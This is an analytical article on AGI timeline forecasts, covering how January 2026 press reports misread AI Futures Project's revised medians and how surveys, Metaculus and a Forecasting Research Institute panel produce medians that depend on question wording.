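The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thought some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility. He also thought many forecasters were updating late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. If so, part of the November shift reflects old evidence.

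Other data point the opposite way. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared the forecasts with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam attributed the difference partly to benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a machine can score. His finding is stronger evidence against the time-horizon method than against the November update, which rests mainly on METR's study of Anthropic. He used little or no Anthropic data because the company had not released comparable detail. Both findings could therefore be correct if Anthropic is ahead of its rivals in automating research.

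## How press reports in January 2026 compared unlike forecasts

AI Futures Project published its new model on 31 December 2025. Within about a week, news outlets in several countries were reporting that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world in 2027 and had now changed the date, usually to 2034. In fact, since AI 2027 came out, his median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half. On 27 January, AI Futures Project posted a clarification in which it complained of substantial errors in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror, and also faulted the Washington Post.

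### Which dates the reports set side by side

Two of the criticised articles are The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* and, from the business magazine Inc., *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026). The technology sites eWeek and TechCentral.ie ran the story on 7 January, as *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* and *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026). Turkey's TRT Haber ran it as *OpenAI'ın eski uzmanından itiraf* ("Confession from OpenAI's former expert"). 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?"), written for Japanese programmers, discussed the revision in more detail. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) still reported the old and new dates in April.

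| Report | Earlier date, and what it was | Later date, and what it was |
|---|---|---|
| The Independent | 2027: the most likely year for automated coding, with superintelligence later that year | The 2030s for coding and 2034 for superintelligence: the new model with Lifland's median parameters |
| *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* | April 2027, for the end of humanity | 2034, for superintelligence: the same model output, given as Kokotajlo's forecast |
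| 一色 | 2027, for AGI and superintelligence together | May 2031 for an automated coder (AC), which the headline turns into AGI, and July 2034 for superintelligence |
| eWeek | 2027, as a "central estimate" | The early 2030s for autonomous AI research, and about 2034 for superintelligence |
| TRT Haber | 2027, for superintelligence | The early 2030s, for superintelligence: apparently the model's date for automated coding |
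| The Guardian and the Daily Mirror, according to the project | The most likely year | The new model with Lifland's median parameters |
| The Washington Post, according to the project | The most likely year | The same model output, and also Kokotajlo's own medians |
| Observer | 2027, for AGI | 2029 to 2032, for AGI: apparently Kokotajlo's and Lifland's January medians for AC |

In most of these rows, the later date isn't an update of the earlier one. The widest mismatch is in the Inc. article, which compares a date for human extinction with one for superintelligence. Its extinction date is also wrong, because the scenario puts extinction around 2030, and only in one of its two endings.

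The Independent and eWeek both noted that the update gave no date for AI destroying or dominating humanity. The April 2025 timeline models, which forecast a superhuman coder (SC), gave no date for extinction either. By comparing a story with a model, the reports make it look as if the authors had withdrawn a date.

### A most likely year against a median

Every outlet that the project accused of this error measured the delay from 2027, the most likely year, to a different kind of date. Kokotajlo's AGI median in April 2025 was already 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Starting from 2027 therefore overstates the delay in Kokotajlo's median by one year and in Lifland's by four.

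The original footnotes to AI 2027 by Kokotajlo and colleagues had already described the scenario as "something like our mode" and the authors' median as somewhat later. In November 2025, weeks before the press reports, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the foreword making the same point. Still, the project accepted some of the blame because it had not shown its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

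eWeek's "central estimate" is a mistake of the same kind. It follows a quotation from a post in which Kokotajlo went on to write that the authors' timelines were "longer than 2027 when we published", so 2027 can't have been at the centre of them. The Independent used this post as his explanation of the December revision. The project's own records list it under November 2025, before the new model came out, as his answer about AGI at the time, "around 2030". The Independent's claim of "about a three-year delay" may come from there, or from comparing the two models' coding dates, but its own dates for superintelligence are seven years apart.

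In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues made the forecasts no easier to compare by announcing that the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen "in 2027 After All". In their 2025 forecast, 2027 had been only the most likely year, whereas they now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

### Whose forecast was 2034?

When the articles appeared, the model's website opened with dates calculated from Lifland's median parameters, and a note at the top left of the page identified them as his. According to AI Futures Project, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror nevertheless implied that the dates were Kokotajlo's. The project then changed the default to Kokotajlo's parameters. His median for AGI was December 2030, about three and a half years before the July 2034 date given for superintelligence.

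The 2034 date wasn't Lifland's median either. His median for AGI, meaning TED-AI, was January 2035, and superintelligence is a higher bar, so he wouldn't have expected it half a year earlier. The dates conflict because July 2034 comes from a single run with median parameters, while January 2035 is his all-things-considered forecast. Without his adjustment of about 1.5 years, the model's median for AGI would be about mid-2036. So the date many readers took for Kokotajlo's new prediction of superintelligence was about two years before the median date for AGI in Lifland's version of the model.

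### Confidence in 2027

AI Futures Project also objected that the Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror implied that its authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027. The Inc. article says outright that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". Even the faster of the two models in the April 2025 forecasts gave SC only about a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

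The launch publicity was less careful. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, summarised the plot as what "we think" will happen, with AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. A reporter working from that summary would have had little reason to suspect that the authors' medians were later. After the articles came out, the project wrote to each publication's contact address. One replied and denied that anything was wrong with its article.

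### Coding dates reported as AGI dates

The wider coverage often confuses milestones, which the clarification doesn't list as a separate error. 一色's headline gives 2031 as the date for AGI, but his text more carefully describes May 2031 as the time when an AC becomes practical and AGI-like abilities begin to show. He concludes that the forecast has slipped by about four years, which is close to Lifland's true change of three and a half. The match is partly luck, because both of his dates are too early and the errors largely cancel. The starting date is too early because it is the most likely year, and the final date because it is for an AC. He also attributes the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips, although most of it came from revised equations and a corrected bug.

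In other reports the errors did not cancel out. TRT Haber reported that the forecast for superintelligence had moved only to the early 2030s. TechCentral.ie announced a later deadline for superintelligent AI, followed by a line saying that the "doomer scenario" had moved to 2030. Together, the January reports dated superintelligence to 2030, the early 2030s and 2034, using the same model and the same social-media post.

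Observer's range of 2029 to 2032 matches the January AC medians, which were late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland. Their AGI medians ran from the end of 2030 to the start of 2035. Observer linked the change to a February review in which the authors found progress running at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, but both sets of medians predate that review. The range was out of date by the time the article appeared, or soon after, because AI Futures Project moved its AC medians to earlier dates on 2 April.

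The critic Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience, made a better comparison. He wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that "we probably won't see AGI this decade". With a median around 2030, Kokotajlo would indeed have given AGI slightly less than an even chance of arriving before 2030. In August 2025, when his median was the end of 2029, he would have put the chance at 50%. But the comparison was fragile, because moving a median near the end of the decade by a few months was enough to put the two men on the same side, even if Marcus expected AGI to take far longer.

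### The like-for-like change

| Forecast | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland, AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years later |
| Lifland, automated coding | 2030, for SC | Early 2032, for AC | About 1.5 years later, for an easier event |

The changes assume the project's convention that a bare year means the middle of that year. "2028" could mean any month in it, so Kokotajlo's forecast moved by between about two and three years, and Lifland's by between three and four. Each man's expected wait for AGI grew by less than his date moved, because nine months passed between the two forecasts. The wait grew by about 1.6 years for Kokotajlo and 2.7 for Lifland.

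Lifland's AGI date moved further than his coding date because the gap between them widened from one year to almost three. Some of the widening comes from a change of milestone, since the first gap starts from SC and the second from AC. In the model run with his median parameters, AC arrives in May 2031 and SC seven months later, in December. If his own forecast had the same spacing, SC would fall in the second half of 2032, a little over two years before AGI. The later SC date would then account for a bit more than two years of his 3.5-year delay, and slower progress after SC would account for the rest.

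Without his adjustments, his model gives an AC in about the second half of 2030 and AGI in about mid-2036. He used his own judgement to cut that gap of roughly six years in half.

Reading an AC date as an AGI date, as Observer apparently did, makes Kokotajlo's January AGI median look about a year earlier than it was and Lifland's three years earlier.

### A record of medians since 2018

The project also published a chart of both men's AGI medians, going back as far as 2018, to correct the impression left by the articles. Lifland's median fell later than Kokotajlo's and rose further, and he noted his reasons for most of the changes.

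| When | Lifland's median | What he says moved it |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | His view was close to Holden Karnofsky's, and he suspected that people drawn to AI safety favoured short timelines |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | He forgets exactly, but probably faster progress such as GPT-4, and perhaps further thought about Cotra's revision |
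| Mid-2024 | 2035 | He forgets, but partly the time he spent around people with shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the AI 2027 model, and higher RE-Bench scores than he would have guessed |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The two finished models, with an allowance for their faults |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the models, and "downlift", signs that AI could slow programmers down |
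| November 2025 | 2035 | Intermediate results from the new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | The new model, adjusted by judgement |

The entries from December 2024 onwards depend heavily on the team's own modelling, so the switch from shortening to lengthening timelines in 2025 is weak evidence that AI progress disappointed him. Much of that change came from discovering that earlier calculations were wrong.

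Lifland's medians from mid-2024 and January 2026 are almost the same, but the people around him partly influenced the first, and he reached the second using a model that did not exist in 2024. Comparing only those two medians would miss what changed in between.

The two oldest points on Kokotajlo's line show how rough the project's inferences can be. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, which the project read as "something like 2070 median". In early 2020 he raised that chance to 40%, the only change he is known to have made, and the project read the new figure as a median of 2050. Both medians depend on assumptions about the years after 2040. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, 30% in 22 years would give a median of about 2061, and 40% in 20 years a median of about 2047. The median would then have fallen by 14 years instead of 20, though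 a distribution with a longer tail could make the fall larger than 20.

The conversion to one definition is loose too. Lifland's 2021 figure was for TAI, and Kokotajlo's April 2025 figure was for the "intelligence explosion". Kokotajlo interpreted the 2018 question, on parity between human and machine intelligence, as something like TED-AI, though its formal conditions might be met earlier. But the project left out Lifland's 2020 median of 2041 for "weakly general AI", because he thought his date for AGI was probably later. Leaving it out seems right, but the chart therefore reflects judgements about which old milestones were close enough to AGI to count.

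Reasons recorded after the fact are hard to test. When Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he named an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic as the main cause, but added that it probably convinced him only because events such as the slowdown in pretraining had already shaped his intuitions. According to the record, he reached the 2027 median because he joined OpenAI in late 2022, but the same record includes his statement that he joined early that year with a median of 2029. These entries don't show whether he changed his mind on arrival or after months of seeing the company's work.

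The two lines are also less independent than they look on a chart. Lifland's model led Kokotajlo to change his median, people with shorter timelines led Lifland to change his, and Kokotajlo moved his to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt. The upward turn in both lines in 2025 is therefore closer to one change of view within a small group than to two forecasters separately reaching the same conclusion.

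An unchanged median can also hide changes in a forecast. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. Each year without AGI rules out the earliest dates in a forecast, which on its own pushes the median later. If a forecaster had given AGI a 10% chance of arriving in those two years and then learned only that it hadn't, their new median would be the date by which they had originally given it a 55% chance of arriving. For the median to stay at 2027, Kokotajlo must have either given those years almost no probability or seen news that moved it earlier by about as much.

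One reader of the clarification said it would have been more interesting to learn what the authors had changed their minds about. In the reader's own example from 2025, strong results in mathematics had made some kinds of AGI more likely in 2026 or 2027, models' uneven abilities had made other kinds less likely before 2030, and higher expected revenue had made enormous training systems more likely in the early 2030s. The reader's median was still around 2032 or 2033, perhaps a year earlier than before.

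## Surveys and forecasting platforms: medians that depend on the question

Most of the medians so far came from models, or from a forecaster's adjustment to a model. Surveys and forecasting platforms instead ask people for dates or probabilities, and the organiser combines the answers into one distribution. Respondents never write down the growth rates or mechanisms behind their answers, so nobody can trace a later median to a change in either. The median can move because people changed their minds, because different people answered, or because the question changed. Only the last is a milestone change, and it is the easiest of the three to check.

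### One survey in four waves

The longest series of this kind began in 2016. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions that year were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. The group ran a fourth wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, reports the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The respondents had recently published at leading machine-learning venues.

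Two of the questions concern AI that can do all human work. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply. For both questions, respondents should ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

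| Wave | Who answered | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences, 21% of those contacted | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues, 15% of those contacted | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 authors from six venues, out of 2,052 who answered (10% of those contacted) | 2042 | 2098 |

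The organisers gave each question to only some respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people answered on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) had only 97 answers on FAOL, so the oldest figure in the last column is the least reliable. Some accounts, including Portfolio's, give the originally published date of 2059 for HLMI in 2022. Later corrections to the code and data cleaning moved it to 2060.

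The 2042 median from the newest wave was in the news in September 2026, but it reflects opinions from December 2024, four months before AI 2027 came out.

### How the answers become a median

For the 2023 figures in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year is the median of the averaged distribution, and it can differ from the date a typical respondent would name.

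Pessimists have a strong effect on such a blend. If someone answered that a milestone would never arrive, the organisers recorded the wait as 100 million years. Such answers make the blended median later, just as the 10% chance that no anchor would be enough made Cotra's median later.

Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both groups used the same definition of HLMI, but the first group's forecasts reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the second group's after 34 years, in 2057.

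The two question formats also gave different medians in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate and weight the two equally. If they had asked everyone for years, the published median would have been 2040 instead of 2047, with no difference in anyone's opinion. The 17-year gap between the formats is larger than the 13-year shift in the published median between 2022 and 2023 that made the news.

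The shift is still meaningful because the organisers mixed the question formats in the same way each time. Even the half of the 2023 respondents with the longer median, 34 years, expected HLMI sooner than the combined 2022 respondents, whose median was 37 years.

### Two dates 69 years apart

The forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) is decades later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. The gap was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, and it has since shrunk to 56.

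Grace and colleagues say they cannot explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but they offer several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Before answering on FAOL, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or estimated when machines would be adopted despite being told not to.

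The disruption clause can't explain much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. In 2023 the blended forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which implies roughly 30% by 2037. FAOL had only a 10% chance by 2037. If disruption alone explained the gap, respondents must have thought a major disaster was about two-thirds likely to hit science within 14 years. Researchers who believed that would probably have mentioned it elsewhere.

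The two dates are only ten years apart at the 10% level but 69 years apart at the 50% level. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the long tail of people who expect the last few jobs to be automated in the next century or never. Small groups of such people can move the FAOL median by decades, which is a reason to view the 2022 median of 2164, based on 202 answers, with some suspicion.

### What the same wording rules out

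Between 2016 and 2024 the median forecast for HLMI moved 19 years earlier, and the forecast wait fell from 45 years to 18. The definition stayed the same, so an easier milestone does not explain the change. That explanation can't be ruled out for most of the revisions in earlier sections.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers that defined HLMI differently. Machines needed to beat only the median paid worker, and only on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) accordingly warns against comparing much of the 2019 survey with its own. A chart that put the 2019 result between the 2016 and 2022 waves would mix forecasts of two different milestones under the same name.

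Even when the wording stays the same, the respondents can change. In 2023 the organisers expanded the survey from two conferences to six venues, but where they checked, respondents from the original two held very similar views to the whole sample. Other differences could matter more. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so if their share rose by 20 percentage points between waves, the median would come roughly two years earlier even if nobody changed their mind. In the 2024 wave, the organisers also removed people they had invited by mistake, which helped reduce the number of answers from 2,052 to 1,580. They think that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where the survey finds its respondents. If company staff have shorter timelines than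 academics, their underrepresentation makes the median later.

Even so, the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between the summer of 2022 and October 2023 looks mostly like a change of belief. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two waves, and the organisers found no difference in the sample that could explain so large a shift. The changes between 2016 and 2022 are harder to explain that way, because the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 26 years later. Both questions kept their wording and the respondents came from the same two conferences, so either researchers had come to expect AI to master all tasks slightly sooner and all jobs much later, or the FAOL figures are mostly noise.

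### Metaculus and its two kinds of general AI

On the forecasting website Metaculus, anybody can enter a probability distribution for a question and revise it later. The site combines these into a community median, which changes daily. It has two questions on general AI, with medians about four years apart, though people often quote a single "Metaculus date for AGI".

One Metaculus (2023) question asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive. To qualify, a single system must be able to do several tasks, all "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". One is to pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an old contest for chatbots that tried to pass as people.

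The other question asks about the first "general AI system", and its tasks need only be ones that some humans can complete. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the forecasting site Manifold, describes the harder Turing test, which lasts two hours, allows images and audio as well as text, and has judges whose job is to expose the machine.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers advice organisation, argues that Metaculus's definition of general AI is both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind, so an AI that could do remote work and help with science might still fail it. It also leaves out long projects and original scientific insight, so an AI could meet it and still be no use for most remote jobs. TED-AI, the AI Futures Project's reading of AGI, leaves out robotics and includes long projects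 and original insight, so a Metaculus date is not a forecast of TED-AI.

Metaculus seems to have renamed the weak question. One web address for it still has the older title, *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, so an old citation of "the Metaculus AGI question" may refer to what is now the weak one. Saved copies of the two questions show no change in the criteria during 2025 or 2026, but they may not capture every edit.

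The medians in the table come from such copies. Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) are the sources for the February and July 2025 readings. The October reading comes from the page of Anthony (2020), who posted the weak question. The Longterm Wiki kept the copies from March and April 2026. The last row is from Metaculus's list of AGI questions.

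| Date of the reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | |
| 30 October 2025 | | June 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| April 2026 | 11 April 2028 | |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

Over the whole period both medians moved later, the weak one by nearly 16 months and the general one by two and a half years. The general median moved more than three years later during 2025, then nine months earlier over the winter. The weak median was 11 months later in April 2026 than in July 2025. The readings were taken on different dates, so most of that shift may have come before November, but the two medians probably moved in opposite directions between autumn 2025 and the following spring.

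### Why a median can slip on good news

The crowd probably became neither more optimistic about the harder system nor more pessimistic about the easier one, since that combination would be odd. Part of the explanation is that a median moves later whenever the earliest forecast dates pass without the system arriving.

In July 2025 the weak question's forecasters gave a 25% chance of arrival by 28 December 2025, 50% by May 2027 and 75% by May 2030. Once the December date had passed with no system clearly meeting the milestone, a forecaster who had learned nothing else would have moved the median to the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5% chance, somewhere in the second half of 2028. The actual median in April 2026 was earlier than that. Although it was 11 months later than the July 2025 median, forecasters had, if anything, become slightly more optimistic about the years still ahead.

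The same arithmetic explains only part of the jump in the general question. In February 2025 its forecasters gave a 25% chance by October 2026. If about a tenth of the probability lay before November 2025, the passage of time alone would move the median from April 2030 to the middle or end of 2031. The remaining year and a half or so, to June 2033, must come from changed opinions or new forecasters. The number of forecasters rose from 1,499 to about 1,800 in those eight months, but Metaculus doesn't publish separate forecasts for old and new members.

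By the winter, forecasters on the general question put little probability on the next few months, so the passage of time hardly affected its median, and encouraging news could move it earlier. The weak question was still losing probability quickly as time passed. The same change in mood would therefore move the general question's median earlier while the weak question's kept drifting later.

This assumes that everyone agrees the weak system did not arrive in 2025, but the rules leave room for doubt. The question resolves when somebody demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, or when developers credibly state that their existing system does. If people dispute this, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote. The official date is the day the public first heard of the system, even if the judgement comes much later, so a few forecasters may still expect a system from 2025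 to qualify.

Medians also depend a good deal on who is forecasting. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. It contrasts them with 33 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting political events, who answered a 2022 survey using the same definition of general AI. Their median answer was a 25% chance by 2048. In February 2025, the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance by October 2026, more than 21 years sooner. News explains some of that difference, since ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts. But no one asked the same 33 people again in 2025, so the effect of the news can't be separated from the effect of the crowd.

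### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median year for AGI was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. Two months later, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was October 2032. The experts and the Metaculus forecasters were answering different questions, so the 18-year gap between their medians doesn't mean they disagree by that much.

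| | Metaculus, first general AI system | Forecasting Research Institute, AGI |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI must do | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and several other tests that some humans can complete | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
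| Physical work | Includes robotics | Leaves it out |
| What sets the date | The public announcement of a system that meets the criteria | The year in which more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists |
| Worlds where it never comes | Count towards the median | Do not count |

The panel gave an 80% chance that a majority of its members would agree that AGI exists before 2100, and the years in the last row, 2050 and 2047, assume that this happens. Without that assumption, the chance reaches 50% in the year when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The experts gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so that year is around 2057. This is approximate, because the 80% and the years are medians over different answers and no single expert need hold both. Still, removing the condition moves the experts' median about seven years later and widens the gap with Metaculus.

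The difference in the row about what sets the date pushes the other way. The panelists were forecasting when most of them would say that AGI exists, which could be later than the year in which it does. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive in 2040 but expects five years of argument about it should answer 2045. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about this panel, objects to treating a forecast of what panelists will say as the probability of the event itself. A reader of the post added, in favour of such questions, that asking people to predict what others will say is a common way to get round their wish to give the respectable answer.

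Researchers already disagree about whether AGI exists, and nobody knows how long that disagreement might last. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the 103 researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 thought AGI already existed. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. That is a lower bar than the panel's, and 103 people is a small sample. But if researchers can disagree about whether an event has already happened, it may be years after the event before a majority agrees that it has.

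The two questions also require different levels of ability, and it is unclear which event is harder. The panel's AGI has to perform at the 90th percentile of professionals on 90% of the tasks in every desk job, which looks far harder than passing a set of tests. But a system could do that and still fail the Metaculus question because it has no robot body. The Institute's post also gives two definitions of AGI. The main text uses the 90th percentile, while a footnote describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote sets a higher standard of performance, but "the vast majority" of tasks is a looser condition than 90% of tasks in every occupation.

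So the 18-year difference reflects a condition, a delay for recognition, a different set of abilities and a different group of people. Only the effect of the condition can be calculated. The experts may well have longer timelines than the Metaculus crowd, but how much longer can't be worked out from these two numbers.

### Do respondents read the definition?

Defining milestones carefully helps only if respondents pay attention to the definitions. If they instead attached a date to a vague idea of very capable AI, they would give the same date however the question defined the milestone.

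The 2019 survey gives this some support. Its definition of HLMI was easier to meet on two counts than the one AI Impacts uses, so its respondents should have given an earlier date. They gave 2060, while the AI Impacts respondents gave 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022 for an AI that had to do everything. These were different people, though, and a difference of opinion could have cancelled out the difference in definition.

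The HLMI and FAOL medians were 69 years apart, which is evidence that respondents weren't all simply dating "AGI". The definitions don't justify this gap, since machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Respondents seem to have reacted to the picture that the wording brings to mind, with "task" suggesting something a computer does and "occupation" suggesting a surgeon or an electrician.

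The difference between answers given as years and answers given as probabilities is evidence that framing affects responses, but it doesn't show that respondents had the wrong event in mind. A person can understand exactly what HLMI is, have no settled view about when it will come, and so rely on the numbers in the question. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Seeing the odds of other unlikely events made their estimates much lower.

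Forecasts for concrete tasks changed less. AI Impacts asked 32 questions about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry as well as a shop assistant, in both 2022 and 2023. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average shift was one year, compared with 13 years for HLMI and 48 for FAOL. Part of the difference is a matter of scale, because most of the narrow tasks were less than ten years away and their dates could not move much earlier. Still, respondents' expectations of what AI would do next changed only modestly while their forecasts for human-level AI shifted by more than a decade. Either they had come to think that the distance from those tasks to human-level AI was much shorter, or a general change of mood had affected their answers to the vaguer questions.

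Metaculus is probably less exposed to this problem than the surveys, because its forecasters have time to read the written criteria and know that somebody will eventually check the answer against them. Its two medians differ by four years in the direction the criteria suggest, as one would expect if forecasters read them. But criteria precise enough to check can miss what people care about, as 80,000 Hours complained.

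Survey respondents pay attention to a question's wording, but their dates depend more on what the wording brings to mind than on what it logically implies. The median from any one survey is therefore weak evidence of when the defined event will happen. Changes between surveys that ask the same question are more informative, because the wording should bring roughly the same things to mind each time. Those associations can still shift. "Unaided machines" may have made respondents think of a robot in 2016 and a chatbot in 2023, in which case they were in effect dating different milestones under identical wording.

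Surveying the same people twice removes one source of movement, the change of respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The "update" in the title of the Institute's post refers to this change. The 2050 and 2047 medians for AGI have no earlier round to compare with, so we cannot yet tell from them whether the panel's timelines are getting shorter or longer.
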